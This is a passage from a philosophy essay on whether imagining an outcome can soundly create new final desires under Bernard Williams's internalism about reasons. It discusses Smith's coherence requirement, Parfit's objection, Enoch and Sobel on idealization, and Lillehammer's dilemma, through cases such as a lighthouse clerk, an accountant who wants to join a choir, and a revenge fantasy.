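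That night he pictures a winter evening there, with nobody to talk to until the supply boat comes on Thursday. Loneliness becomes salient at −6, the job falls to −1, and he decides to stay. Later in the week he pictures the lamp turning in bad weather and a trawler changing course because of it. Keeping ships safe becomes salient at 4. The job rises to 3, and he decides to take it after all.

| Salient properties of the job | Job | Staying | He prefers |
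|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet (3), pay (2) | 5 | 2 | the job |
| Quiet (3), pay (2), loneliness (−6) | −1 | 2 | staying |
| Quiet (3), pay (2), loneliness (−6), keeping ships safe (4) | 3 | 2 | the job |

Suppose the clerk had always been disposed to give keeping ships safe a weight of 4, but this had never affected a choice because he had never thought about it. Picturing the trawler then made it salient. Now suppose instead that keeping ships safe was worth nothing to him until that evening, when picturing the trawler gave it a weight of 4. In either case he takes the job at first, then decides to stay, then takes it again. The two histories differ only in how much weight he gave to keeping ships safe before it became salient, when its weight could not affect his choices.

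The point doesn't depend on the numbers. Dietrich and List observe that two weighing relations generate the same preferences if they agree on every pair of property sets the person could actually have to compare. Even if the clerk's weighing relation did change that evening, we could describe all his choices equally well by supposing he had the later relation from the start. His choices also don't show that the new weight is 4, since any weight above 3 would have brought him back to the job.

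Asking him a month earlier whether he cared about keeping ships safe might not have revealed whether the concern was already there. A question that got him to picture the ships might have created the concern. If a dry question had not interested him, that would not show that he lacked the concern, because perhaps the property becomes salient only when he understands what it is like. Measuring how much he wants the job before and after he imagines it, as in laboratory experiments on imagining, would not help either, because his desire would increase whether the concern was new or already there.

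Repeated choices can count against the assumption of a fixed ranking, but only for properties that have already been salient at least once. If the clerk later faced the same choice with the same properties salient and preferred to stay, his weighing relation must have changed, unless another property had become salient without anyone noticing. Repeated choices cannot show what weight a property had before it first became salient.

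Dietrich and List say that a person forms preferences by coming to focus on certain properties, "and by taking on a weighing relation in the first place", but they don't explain how that happens. They also describe a second interpretation, in which the weighing relation is itself a deeper set of preferences about options as the person perceives them. On that interpretation, the clerk's perception of the lighthouse changed but his fundamental preferences didn't. They think the choice between the interpretations is partly subjective and that psychology may ultimately have to settle it. A machine with a fixed utility function would be easier to classify, because its designers could look up the utilities it assigns.

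### A dilemma about dispositions

On the reading Dietrich and List call thinnest, the weighing relation is a set of dispositions. Saying that the clerk gave keeping ships safe a weight of 4 before he thought about it just means that he was disposed to prefer a job with that property once it became salient. The accountant was likewise disposed to want to sing once she pictured the rehearsal. Do such dispositions belong to a person's motivational set, S?

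Suppose that they all do. Then the accountant's desire has a source in her S, and Williams can say that she deliberated from motivations she already had. But whenever someone forms a desire in some way, they must have been disposed to form it in that way. If a stirring enough speech would have made Owen Wingrave want to enlist, then he already had a disposition to want to enlist on hearing it, and his S contained a source for the desire that his family hoped to give him. Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, shows that such facts are easy to come by, since one can always say that a person would share the president's desires if they were constructed to share them. Phan also asks why Williams should connect our reasons to what we would want with the relevant information, rather than to what we would want if we had been born a hundred years earlier. If S contains every disposition to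 form a desire, almost nothing lies outside it. Whether someone has a reason would then depend almost entirely on which deliberative routes are sound, rather than on the person's existing motivations.

If instead dispositions of this kind do not belong to S, then S has content again, and nothing in Owen's S leads to the army. But the accountant's desire then seems to have no source in her S either. Williams would have to say either that her imagining was not deliberation, although he had listed imagination as part of deliberation, or that deliberation can create a motivation without starting from one. His argument against external reasons depended on denying that deliberation can do this.

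Millgram (1996), in *Williams' Argument Against External Reasons*, approaches the same problem through instrumentalism, which Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Millgram asked what might lead someone to doubt the principle on which Williams's argument depends, and concluded that internalism and instrumentalism stand or fall more or less together. In his view, the remaining question is whether there are forms of practical inference that do not aim at satisfying desires. He also rejected the defences of instrumentalism he had met most often in conversation, including appeals to imagination and to dispositional desires.

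An instrumentalist can give two answers about someone who seems to have reasoned her way to a new end, but neither works as it stands. The first is that imagination gave her the end. If imagining is part of her reasoning, then reasoning does more than find means, which instrumentalists deny. If it is not part of her reasoning, it only causes the desire, as an empty stomach causes a desire for food. The second answer is that she had wanted the end dispositionally all along. But a disposition to come to want something is not yet a way of wanting it, just as a fragile glass is not already partly broken. To insist that the accountant must have wanted to sing before, because she wants to now, is to assume that new ends are impossible.

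I think the best reply on Williams's behalf is to admit some dispositions to S and exclude others. He had reason to do this, since his own list of what S contains includes dispositions of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction. The accountant may always have delighted in separate things coming together well, as when a set of books balances or, in her girlhood, when she watched rowers find their stroke. If so, her response to the choir came from a broader disposition that already affected what she noticed and enjoyed. That disposition also makes sense of why *this* description moved her when a description of the choir's summer outing would not have. Owen's openness to a stirring speech, by contrast, has nothing to do with what the army is like, since an equally good speaker could have stirred him to join the navy or a monastery.

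On this view, a disposition belongs to S if it already shows in how the person feels, attends or acts in other situations, and if it responds to what the new object is like. The accountant's desire can therefore have a source in her S and still be new. She wants to sing for its own sake, not as a means to a feeling of things coming right, and she had no such desire before that afternoon. The same test could decide the clerk's case. If he had once volunteered for a lifeboat crew, or followed reports of shipwrecks with dread, we would have reason to say that his concern for ships grew out of something already in his S, even though his choices between the two jobs could never show it.

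The reply keeps Sinhababu's principle only if we count the accountant's delight in things coming right as a desire. Sinhababu notes that critics accuse Humeans of switching between a broad sense of "desire", which makes their theory nearly trivial, and a narrower sense, which makes it false. Williams can use the broad sense openly, as he did in describing S. But he can't then claim that every final desire comes from an earlier desire in the narrower sense, since the accountant's does not.

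Some people's new desires may have no such background. A second accountant, for example, might never have cared about anything of the kind, yet the same description of a rehearsal might make her want to sing too. Williams would have to treat her wish like a sudden hunger. She may have a reason to join the choir now that she wants to. But if her friend had told her beforehand that she already had one, he would have been wrong, though the same claim would have been true of the first accountant.

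## When a desire formed by imagining is soundly formed

Williams accepted that other people's persuasion can help someone deliberate, but in *Internal and external reasons* he gave no weight to the "moving rhetoric" by which Owen Wingrave's family might win him over to the army. The difference between helpful persuasion and mere rhetoric isn't always easy to see.

The case is clear enough if Owen's family talk only about shame and dead ancestors until he gives in, because he then knows no more about the army than he did before. But rhetoric often works by getting people to picture things. Suppose instead a relative truthfully describes a column of men singing on a night march, and how a frightened recruit will follow an officer he trusts. Owen has never pictured either, and by midnight he wants to be that officer. Rhetoric has persuaded him, but it has also given him a more concrete sense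 of one part of army life.

Whether Owen deliberated soundly matters mostly for whether, before dinner, he had an internal reason to enlist. Now that he wants to lead men at night, he may well have one. But if his family said that morning that he already had one, they were right only if sound deliberation could have led from his motivations at the time to this desire.

Williams also says that an element of S that a person doesn't know about gives them a reason for an action only if the action could answer a deliberative question that the element helps to form. An unconscious motive may explain an action without meeting this condition, because the action is related to the motive only symbolically. Suppose Owen warms to the officer in the dark because he unconsciously wants his dead father back. Enlisting may symbolize getting his father back, but it doesn't answer the question of how to do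 so. So an image can draw on an element of a person's S and produce a desire even when no sound route leads from that element to the desire.

### Smith's puzzle about knowledge and imagination

In *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, Michael Smith (2012) thinks that the place of imagination in Williams's account is puzzling in itself. On his reading of Williams, a desire must meet two conditions to be one that a person would have after deliberating correctly. The person would have it if they knew all the relevant facts, and they would have it if they fully and accurately imagined what its object would be like. Smith points out that a rationalist account can be understood as giving knowledge and imagination the same roles, so Williams's official account looks just like his opponents', even though he is supposed to be an anti-rationalist.

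Rationalists here are, roughly, those who think we can use reason to work out what to want for its own sake. They have an obvious use for imagination, since picturing something might help us find out whether it is worth wanting. Anti-rationalists don't think there is any such fact to find out. For them, imagining seems to be either a way of learning ordinary facts, which the knowledge condition already covers, or something that merely causes a desire, as alcohol can, without justifying it.

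For example, suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend the winter at an Antarctic research station. If she knows all the relevant facts, she knows that the sun won't rise for weeks, that the same twelve people will eat every meal together, and that she will be restless in June and oddly happy in July. If the facts about what the winter would be like are relevant, she knows those too. So she already knows everything she could learn by imagining it.

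Perhaps nobody can know what an experience is like without having or imagining it, but that makes imagining a way of getting knowledge, so the separate condition is still redundant. A better defence of the condition is that people know many things they aren't thinking about, and imagining brings these to mind, much as properties become salient in Dietrich and List's model. This explains why imagining changes what people want, but not why the desires they have while picturing something should count as more correct than the ones they have when they aren't picturing it.

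Imagining could also add a response. The list of facts may leave the woman unmoved, while picturing the common room in July, with a storm outside and someone losing badly at cards, may please her. Her pleasure isn't a fact about Antarctica that she had failed to learn. Smith's solution starts from this kind of response.

### How the coherence requirement works

In his earlier work, Smith defended what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an action-based theory of desire. On this theory, Janet's wanting a yellow mango is just a readiness to do what she thinks will get her one, such as looking in the fridge or going out to buy a mango. She can have this desire without acting on it, because she may want something else more or be asleep. Since pleasure has no role in the theory, the theory doesn't explain why imagining a mango should affect whether she ought to want one.

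His later account, as restated in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024), adds pleasure. It holds that a final desire consists of an affective disposition and a motivational one. The affective disposition is to be pleased by the desired thing when imagining it, because of what the thing is like in itself. The motivational disposition is to do what one believes will bring the thing about.

A person can have one of these dispositions without the other. The woman might feel pleasure whenever she pictures the station and yet have no inclination to apply, even with the form in front of her. She would then have only half of a desire. Smith says that coherence requires anyone who is disposed to be pleased by imagining something for what it is to be disposed to bring it about as well. He offers this as the best interpretation of Williams's idea that we are open to criticism if we fail to want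 something that we would want if we imagined it vividly.

Under this requirement, imagination can do something that knowledge can't, since a person can know every relevant fact and still have dispositions that don't match each other. An anti-rationalist can also accept the requirement, because it locates the woman's fault in how her own dispositions fit together. We can therefore criticise her without claiming that Antarctic winters are worth wanting. The requirement also shows how a new final desire might be rational without being a means to anything. When the accountant pictured the rehearsal, she enjoyed the sound of the four parts fitting together, and by coming to want to sing, she brought her motivation into line with her pleasure.

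Smith's phrase about what the thing is like in itself does a lot of the work here. If Owen enjoys the thought of the night march because of the singing and the trust, coherence favours his wanting to be there. If what he enjoys is the approval around the dinner table, the requirement gives him no push towards the army at all. (He could get the approval by promising to enlist and then changing his mind.)

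As Smith (2024) states the requirement, someone who takes pleasure in the thought of something must be motivated to pursue it, but motivation without such pleasure is allowed. A man who straightens every crooked picture he passes doesn't violate it, even if the thought of straight pictures gives him no pleasure.

It is also not obvious that the two dispositions ought to match. *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of a book about how we explain actions, treats affective desires as distinct from the goal states with which many philosophers conflate them. If that is right, Smith can't support his requirement just by saying that the dispositions are halves of one thing. He needs an argument that people whose feelings and goals diverge are making a mistake, and some of them don't seem to be.

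### Someone who enjoys imagining revenge

Marta's manager took the credit for two years of her work. On the bus home she pictures the whole company learning the truth at the annual meeting while he stammers at the lectern, and she enjoys it enormously. But she doesn't want it to happen. When a colleague offered to arrange it, she said no and wasn't tempted. Smith's requirement seems to imply that Marta is incoherent because she lacks a desire for revenge, when it seems that having the desire would be the fault.

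Smith could reply that the humiliation isn't what pleases her. Perhaps she enjoys feeling powerful during the bus ride, and would enjoy a story about an invented manager just as much. This is probably true of many revenge fantasies, but probably not all, since some people would enjoy the fantasy much less if it were about anyone else.

He could also say that Marta does have some disposition to take revenge, which her decency outweighs, just as Janet may want a mango but stay on the sofa. But Marta wasn't tempted when her colleague made the offer. If enjoying the daydream were enough to show that she had the disposition, nobody could violate the requirement, so it would no longer be a requirement.

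Or perhaps Marta's picture is incomplete. She has left out the manager's daughter, who is sitting in the second row, and Marta would stop enjoying the scene if she included her. That may well be true of Marta, but a more callous person might picture the daughter and enjoy the scene just as much.

The most promising reply is that the requirement rules out a combination and can be met by changing either part. Smith uses the term "wide-scope" for a similar requirement, which links a person's desires to their beliefs about what is desirable. If the requirement on pleasure is also wide-scope, Marta can meet it by ceasing to enjoy her fantasy. But the accountant can then meet it by ceasing to enjoy the thought of the rehearsal, so coherence would no longer favour her new desire over her old indifference. The requirement therefore has trouble giving the right answer in both cases, because if it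 is strict enough to make the accountant's desire rationally required, it seems to require Marta's desire for revenge as well.

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues that no such mismatch can arise, because to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when one imagines it. On this view, Marta does want revenge, whatever she tells her colleague. The accountant also wanted to sing before her friend mentioned the choir, since she was already disposed to enjoy imagining it. Imagination would then only reveal final desires of this kind, never create them. That is hard to accept, and Marta's case is a reason to reject it, because she is most naturally described as enjoying the thought of revenge without wanting it.

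### Systematic justification

The difference between Marta and the accountant may lie in what else they care about. Smith had proposed a way to take this into account in an article he wrote long before he addressed the puzzle. As Overton (1996) reports, he held there that an action's being desirable for someone is analytically connected to their wanting to do it if they were fully rational. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what being fully rational includes. In *Internal Reasons*, Smith (1995) accepted the conditions he found in Williams: having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly. But he argued that Williams had left out an important part of deliberating correctly.

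Imagining alone does not provide systematic justification, which Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, describes as trying to fit each underived desire into a more coherent and unified set. Someone with many specific desires looks for a more general one that would cover them, and is inclined to drop any desire that fits nowhere. When imagining, a person tests one object at a time by how they respond to it, but to justify the desire systematically they must test that response against all the others.

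This gives plausible verdicts in both cases. The accountant's wish to sing fits with her pleasure in balanced books and well-timed rowers, since all three reflect a general delight in separate things coming together. If Marta otherwise hates to see people shamed, a desire to see her manager humiliated would conflict with the rest of what she wants. So the accountant has some reason to keep her new desire and act on it, while Marta has some reason to give hers up.

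Hills, however, argues that rationality doesn't require people to systematise their desires. Someone with five dollars may want to give five dollars to the Red Cross and five to the March of Dimes. He can't do both, but it would be no improvement if he stopped caring about one of the charities. Neither desire is a mistake, whereas at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false.

Rationality also doesn't seem to require people to generalise. Hills imagines someone who likes greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. This person might conclude that she loves dogs, but that would commit her to loving Scottish terriers, which she has never met and might dislike. Hills argues that refusing to generalise is no more irrational than it would have been for Europeans who had seen only white swans to hold off concluding that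 all swans are white.

This seems right, and imagination strengthens the point. Picturing or visiting a terrier is a better way for her to find out whether she would like one than deducing the answer from her other tastes. If the accountant had cared for nothing remotely like a choir, her wish to sing would have been less unified with her other desires, but it is hard to see why having that wish would have been a mistake.

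In 2024 Smith still defends a weaker version of the idea, that we can criticise final desires for not being suitably general or for not belonging to a unified set. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, attacked the proposal, and Smith replies that Parfit shows at most that some final desires are exempt from these criticisms. An isolated wish to sing could be one of them. Smith also grants that people with general and unified desires may still want very different things, which undermines his old hope that fully rational people would all converge in their desires.

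### Reasons that come from imagined satisfaction

Smith's proposals concern what a person must want in order to be coherent. The philosopher Uku Tooming takes a different approach in *Desire's Own Reasons*, arguing that imagining a desire's satisfaction can give a person reasons for that desire.

It helps to separate reasons for wanting something from the advantages of having the desire. Suppose a doctor tells a convalescent that he would recover faster if he wanted his soup. That gives him a reason to work up an appetite, but it isn't a point in favour of the soup itself. If he imagines eating the soup and finds the thought delicious, he has a consideration that does concern the soup. Only this second consideration looks like a reason for wanting, in the way that evidence is a reason for believing.

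Smith discusses a way to make that comparison exact, which he credits to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A belief is correct when it is true, so reasons for the belief are considerations that support its truth. Likewise, a final desire is correct when its object is desirable, so reasons for the desire are considerations that support its object's desirability. If imagined satisfaction gives reasons in this way, it does so as evidence that something is worth wanting, which is how the rationalist already uses imagination. Avoiding that result requires saying that imagined satisfaction by itself counts in favour of the desire.

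Either way, a reason can favour a desire without requiring it. The accountant's pleasure can favour her wish to sing, but she is not at fault if she stays at home. Marta's pleasure may give her a reason for wanting revenge, but a weak one that others easily outweigh. Some readers will think that she has no such reason at all. To defend that view, we would have to explain why her imagining fails to give a reason when the accountant's succeeds, so we still need a test for which imaginings give reasons.

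### What a test of soundness would have to do

The first condition to consider is accuracy, which Smith's reading of Williams already includes. A man who longs to keep bees because he pictures bees that never sting has formed his desire badly. But not every inaccuracy matters. The accountant may have pictured the choir in a stone church when it rehearses in a school gym. If she wants the sound, the mistake is harmless. We can therefore apply Williams's rule about false beliefs and object to an inaccuracy only when the desire depends on it.

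Even with that repair, requiring accuracy is too permissive. Everything Owen's relative told him about the night march was true. Vogt's patient with toothache pictured the dentist's chair accurately, but she would still have been wrong to give up her wish to go.

Owen's relative did leave things out, such as the months of boredom and the people Owen might have to shoot. Owen hates what military life means, so his new desire would probably not survive a fuller picture. Perhaps, then, the imagining should be complete as well as accurate, though more detail doesn't always lead to better desires. Suppose a woman wants to give a kidney to her cousin. She pictures the operation minute by minute, including the incision and the clamps, and is so revolted that she no longer wants to do it. Her picture is now more complete, but few of us would say she sees more clearly whether to help her cousin.

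Imagining everything completely would also spoil Nate's surprise party and make Archie sensitive enough to attend the funeral. Smith handles these two cases by treating a person's idealised self as an adviser, and asking what that self would want the actual person to do, rather than what it would do in their place. An adviser who knew about the party would want the ignorant Nate to walk in, and a sensitive Archie would want the insensitive one to stay away. But the desire then belongs to the adviser. Nate can't form it by imagining the party completely himself, whereas Williams wanted reasons to be conclusions that people could reach by their own deliberation.

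Requiring imagination to be accurate and complete does not rule out desires that come from a mood. Hills notes that Smith worried in 1995 about how Williams's conditions would handle emotions such as anger. An angry man may have all the facts right, imagine hitting someone and everything that would follow, and still want to do it. Lillehammer describes internalists as letting a person's present desires constrain the deliberation that leads to new ones, sometimes only after false beliefs and "psychological anomalies" have been removed. Anger can presumably be such an anomaly, but we would need a way to tell when it is.

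One imperfect test is whether the desire returns when the person imagines the same thing on another day. The angry man's wish to strike probably won't, and neither will Owen's wish to enlist if the dinner merely intoxicated him. But some bad desires are stable. A grudge can produce the same wish for revenge every night for ten years, and Dietrich and List's recovering drinker would feel the pull of the wine each time he entered the bar. Good desires can also fade. Someone who pictures a reunion with an old friend a hundred times may feel nothing by the end, though there was nothing wrong with wanting it.

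Endorsement afterwards is the most appealing test, because it leaves the verdict to the person concerned. The recovering drinker wants the wine but wishes he didn't, so his desire fails. But whatever produces a desire may also produce the endorsement. Williams says that a man who believes that family honour gives him a reason also has dispositions of approval, sentiment and emotional reaction. If the speech works on Owen, he will approve of his new desire and perhaps be grateful to his family for it. That morning he would have been appalled by it, and the test doesn't specify which of the two judgements counts.

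A person can disapprove of a desire that seems sound. Consider a man whose strict upbringing taught him that dancing is shameful. He imagines a village dance accurately and in some detail, and finds that he would love to be there. He disapproves of this desire for years, but the fault more plausibly lies in his disapproval than in the desire.

The most defensible test probably combines accuracy with limited completeness. A desire formed by imagining is soundly formed if the person is responding to features the object would really have, and if they would still have the desire after picturing the other details *they* consider relevant to the choice. Owen's wish fails because he already cares about what soldiers do to other people, and his relative kept that out of view. The kidney donor's original wish passes if she regards the clamps as something to get through, not as a reason against helping.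 The accountant's wish passes if the tedium of learning her part wouldn't put her off.

Marta's case remains difficult. If she came to want revenge after picturing every detail she thinks relevant, her desire would pass the test. Williams would probably accept the desire too, since he held that someone can be cruel without being irrational. The test also leaves borderline cases, because people are often unsure which details matter to them. These wouldn't have troubled Williams, who wrote that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought and inspiration. A more serious objection for him would be that when we decide which details a person ought to picture, we are already applying a standard that isn't theirs.

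## Whether the imaginative route relies on external standards

Williams has to say which imaginings count, because otherwise the rhetoric of Owen's family would count too. But if he says that people ought to picture an outcome properly before they trust a desire for it, he seems to hold them to an external standard, one that binds them regardless of what they already care about. Several philosophers have argued that internalism is self-defeating in this way.

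1. People should imagine an outcome fully before they trust a desire for it.
2. That advice makes sense only if the outcome may have features that are worth wanting or worth avoiding.
3. If it has such features, they give people reasons to want it or avoid it, whatever their present motivations.
4. So anyone who gives the advice already accepts reasons that don't depend on people's motivations.

Internalists need premise 1 to say that the villager's sketchy wish for a resort gave him no reason to promote one. Premise 2 is easier to resist. Someone who advises the accountant to picture a rehearsal may mean only that she will find out whether she wants to sing. To defend premise 2, critics have to show that this modest reading doesn't explain why the advice is good.

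### Parfit's objection and Smith's reply

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit called people "subjectivists" if they derive all reasons from desires, including the desires we would have after deliberating well. Objectivists derive reasons from what the objects of our desires are like. Both sides advise us to learn about the possible outcomes of our acts before we make an important decision. Parfit thought this advice assumes that outcomes may have intrinsic features that give us reasons to want them or to prevent them. He argued that subjectivists can't justify their own advice because they deny such reasons exist.

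Parfit let subjectivists about reasons keep imagination as a rule of deliberation. Smith's *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* quotes a passage in which he says that people are *procedurally* rational if they try to imagine fully the important effects of their options, avoid wishful thinking, assess probabilities correctly and follow similar rules. These rules concern how people choose. To be *substantively* rational, people must also want certain things, such as to avoid future agony, because of what those things are like. Parfit thought that someone could follow all the procedural rules and still care about almost anything.

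Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* quotes an earlier paper in which Parfit describes a smoker who doesn't care about his further future and would remain indifferent after informed deliberation. If this smoker pictures the hospital ward and the oxygen mask as vividly as anyone could and still doesn't care, desire-based theories imply that he has no reason now to stop smoking. An objectivist can say that he pictured something terrible and failed to respond to it.

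Parfit also thought that desires nobody has reason to have cannot give anyone reasons, and that theories which rely on them are "built on sand". Picturing the rehearsal makes the accountant's wish to sing better informed, but if nothing about singing gives her a reason to want it, the wish is as arbitrary as before. Heathwood adds that such desires would still be arbitrary if everyone who deliberated well ended up with the same ones, because there would be no reason to have those desires instead of none. Objectivists think it is better for explanations to end in the fact that some things simply give us reason to want them, but it isn't obvious that this is less arbitrary than ending with a desire.

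Smith replies that Parfit fails to distinguish subjectivists' starting claims from the claims they can derive. Smith starts from two capacities, one for forming beliefs on the basis of reasons and one for realising desires. The two can conflict, as when someone wants something to be true so badly that they come to believe it. He suggests that they fit together fully only in a person who has certain final desires, including a desire not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities. Agony would make it hard to think or act, so such a person would also want to avoid it. If this works, subjectivists can say that the smoker has a reason to avoid the agony his illness may bring, without assuming at the start that agony is worth avoiding. *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* reports that Smith had already argued in 2009 that Parfit's line between procedure and substance collapses.

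The reply may save subjectivism, but it doesn't help Williams much. Smith's derived desires bind everyone, whatever they cared about beforehand, so they work as an external standard even if they come from the structure of agency. Imagination also plays no part in the derivation. The smoker should avoid agony because it would stop him thinking, whether or not he ever pictures it. People who do picture agony recoil from how it would feel, and Smith needs his separate coherence requirement, which links what we want to what we enjoy imagining, to give that response any authority.

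Smith is more persuasive when he asks objectivists to explain their own view. Even if picturing an outcome reveals some goodness in it that doesn't depend on us, why is that a reason to *want* the outcome? Lying to the security guard may be a good next move for a burglar, but this gives nobody a reason to want the burglar to lie. Parfit answered that calling something good, in his sense, roughly means that it has features that give us reasons to want or choose it. Smith thinks this leads to a regress. On the account he takes from Thomson, a reason to want something is a reason to believe that it is desirable. If "desirable" means that there is reason to want the thing, then we have a reason to believe that there is a reason to believe, and so on without end. Smith avoids the regress by defining the desirable as what we would want if we were fully informed and rational. Premise 3 therefore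 needs more defence than it first appears to.

### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) attacks the modest reading of the advice more directly. "Idealization" means basing a person's reasons or good on what they would want if they were better informed or more imaginative. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) summarises Enoch's case and tries to answer it.

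Enoch compares desires to a watch. People who want to know the time have good reason to change the battery and clean the mechanism, because a well-kept watch is more likely to show the correct time. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery wouldn't be a defect, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Likewise, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, improving the conditions under which they want things seems pointless. Improving those conditions makes sense if we use desires to detect value that was already there.

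Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing. One is that informed desires match our judgements about what benefits people much better than uninformed ones do. He replies that many theories could be adjusted to give the right answers, and each would still need a rationale. Another comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who had observed that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we ordinarily try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the result more. Enoch accepts that we do this, but thinks we do it because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to get right.

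He concedes that philosophers who openly revise our ordinary thinking about value can keep the practice of imagining and drop the belief behind it. Sobel points out that many defenders of idealization have offered their theories as revisions of this kind, and he counts Williams among them. That classification is debatable, since Williams seemed to be explaining what claims about reasons already mean.

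Sobel himself replies that the idealizer is trying to get something right, but not a fact about value. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might rinse her mouth between flavours, taste each when she is equally hungry, and change the order in case toothpaste has spoiled the first one. She wants to know what each flavour tastes like, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste. She isn't trying to discover which flavour she *ought* to prefer.

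Imagining an outcome can serve the same purpose. If the villager wants the resort only because he pictures it without noise or empty houses, his desire is in one sense for some other place. Sobel thinks this is what we mean when we say that someone didn't "really" want a thing. Subjectivists therefore have a reason of their own to prefer informed desires, since such desires respond to what their objects are actually like. Sobel also doubts that anyone idealizes desires just to get the answers they already favour, because it is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

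The ice cream taster may have wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, in which case she learns from her tests only how to get it. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch thinks that giving special authority to final desires needs a justification too. This reply works against Enoch, but not against somebody who accepts the special authority of final desires. Williams needs imagining to change what people want for its own sake, and the ice cream test doesn't show that imagining can do this.

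Sobel's account fits the villager better than the accountant, who had no desire to correct. His example closest to hers is a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. He says pineapple would benefit this person anyway, because it suits their tastes. He could add that the accountant's earlier indifference was hardly a response to the rehearsal, since she had never imagined one. This is a good reason to give her later response more weight than her earlier lack of one, and it doesn't assume that choirs are worth joining.

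Sobel admits that this rationale has limits. An idealization is justified only so far as it can provide an accurate forecast, and some forecasts may be impossible. In the 1990s he had argued that nobody could sample all their possible first kisses, because after a few, the next could no longer feel like a first.

Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he complains again that philosophers who ground value in our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. The later *Normative Reasons* answers him by comparing value with colour. Even if an object's colour depends on how people see it, we can still specify the conditions under which they see it correctly. A navy coat may look black in a dim shop, and we can carry it to the door to check without supposing that its colour is independent of how things look. On this view, talk about reasons presupposes only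 that we can misrepresent things. The comparison does weaken the example of the watch. But while we agree that daylight is the right light for judging a coat's colour, we have no such agreement about how vividly, or in what mood, someone should picture an operation before deciding whether to donate a kidney.

### Lillehammer's dilemma

Even if internalists can explain why they idealize, they still have to say what makes a deliberative route sound. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, argues that they can't do so consistently, whether or not soundness depends on what the person currently wants.

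Suppose the imaginative route does rely on an external standard of sound deliberation. The standard might be that people deliberate soundly when they reason in whatever way they want to. But someone might want to act only on false beliefs, and they couldn't follow that rule without some true beliefs about which of their beliefs were false. Or sound deliberation might be whatever satisfies the person's desires. But people sometimes get what they want through a lucky miscalculation, which isn't sound reasoning. Appealing to the desires a person would have after deliberating soundly doesn't help, since soundness is what we are trying to explain.

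Suppose instead that soundness doesn't depend on present desires. Then some ways of deliberating are correct for people whatever they want. Deliberating is something people do, so Lillehammer concludes that they have external reasons to do it in one way rather than another.

He develops the point with the example of a man who can't picture how his actions affect others. The man would want different things if he could picture this, but he can't reach those desires by deliberating, because he is bad at it. He would need something like therapy. An internalist can turn to Smith's idealised adviser, but then needs a standard for the idealising, and the man's present desires don't supply one.

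Lillehammer also rules out borrowing the standard from theoretical reason, the kind that governs belief. Internalists hold that a person might have no reason to care whether their beliefs fit the evidence. Lillehammer infers that internalists can't assume such a person has a reason to deliberate well.

The argument is weakest in its step from a standard to a reason. The rules of long division settle whether an answer is correct, but they don't give anyone a reason to divide. Similarly, an internalist can say that imagining an outcome well is part of what "sound" means without saying that everyone has a reason to imagine outcomes. Lillehammer's conclusion requires that everyone have such a reason. This still leaves Enoch's question of why soundness should include imagination and exclude rhetoric, to which Sobel has at least a partial answer.

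Including imagination in soundness also has milder consequences than including morality or prudence would. Thomas (2002), in *Internal Reasons and Contractualist Impartiality*, credits John Skorupski with the observation that if a principle is part of every sound route by definition, everyone will reach that principle, whatever they start from. So if soundness included prudence by definition, the smoker would automatically have a reason to stop. Including imagination gives everyone the same exercise but doesn't determine what they want afterwards. It is a thin external standard for deliberating, and it doesn't by itself give anyone an external reason to do anything else.

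### Williams's appeal to an interest in correct information

Williams didn't want even a thin external standard. In 1989 he appealed to every deliberator's interest in being correctly informed, intending to draw the standard from the person's own motivations.

Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, raises two objections to Williams. First, Williams demanded an argument from anyone who claimed that rational people are committed to morality, but he gave none for his own claim that they all want to be correctly informed. Second, even if they do all want this, it follows only that they have a reason to *become* informed, not that being informed is part of deliberating soundly. Similarly, if all rational people wanted to look at great paintings instead of imitations, sound deliberation wouldn't have to take place in front of great paintings.

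Extending Williams's reply to cover imagination creates a further difficulty. Henrik is deciding whether to move his mother into a care home. He has read the inspection reports and talked to the staff. He knows she will cry in the first week and ask for her cat, and after a month she will mostly settle. His sister tells him to picture her first evening there. He says he knows how it will go and would prefer not to.

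If picturing the evening would teach him something, such as how lonely the room will feel to her once the door closes, an interest in correct information gives him a motive to picture it. But suppose, as in Smith's puzzle, that he already knows this, because he was homesick as a boy, remembers what it was like, and correctly believes that she will feel the same. Then picturing the evening would only change how much the facts affect him, and he can be fully informed without it. Williams also spoke of being "rationally" as well as factually well informed, but that helps only if we have already decided that reasoning well includes picturing things.

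Most people who refuse to picture something do so because they are afraid of what they will find. If Henrik suspects that picturing the evening would change his mind, he already cares what he would want after picturing it, and his sister can appeal to that. This case fits the philosopher Connie Rosati's theory, which Sobel describes as a two-tier internalism about a person's good. On this theory, what someone would want under improved conditions counts only if they would care about what they would want under those conditions when thinking about it in the best circumstances ordinarily available.

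But another man in Henrik's position might refuse to picture the evening without dreading it. He has learned that vivid scenes make him sentimental, and he trusts the decision he reached from the list of facts. He may be right about himself, as the kidney donor would have been if she had refused to picture the clamps. On an account like Rosati's, what he would want after picturing the evening has no authority for him. So Williams can base the standard for imagining on people's own motivations, but then imagination is part of sound deliberation only for people who care what it would lead them to want. Sobel's account gives imagination a more general role, because he counts an accurate impression of what an option would be like among the facts to get right. It does so by making accuracy about the object a standard for everyone's desires, whether or not they care about accuracy.

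### Murdoch on imagination as seeing

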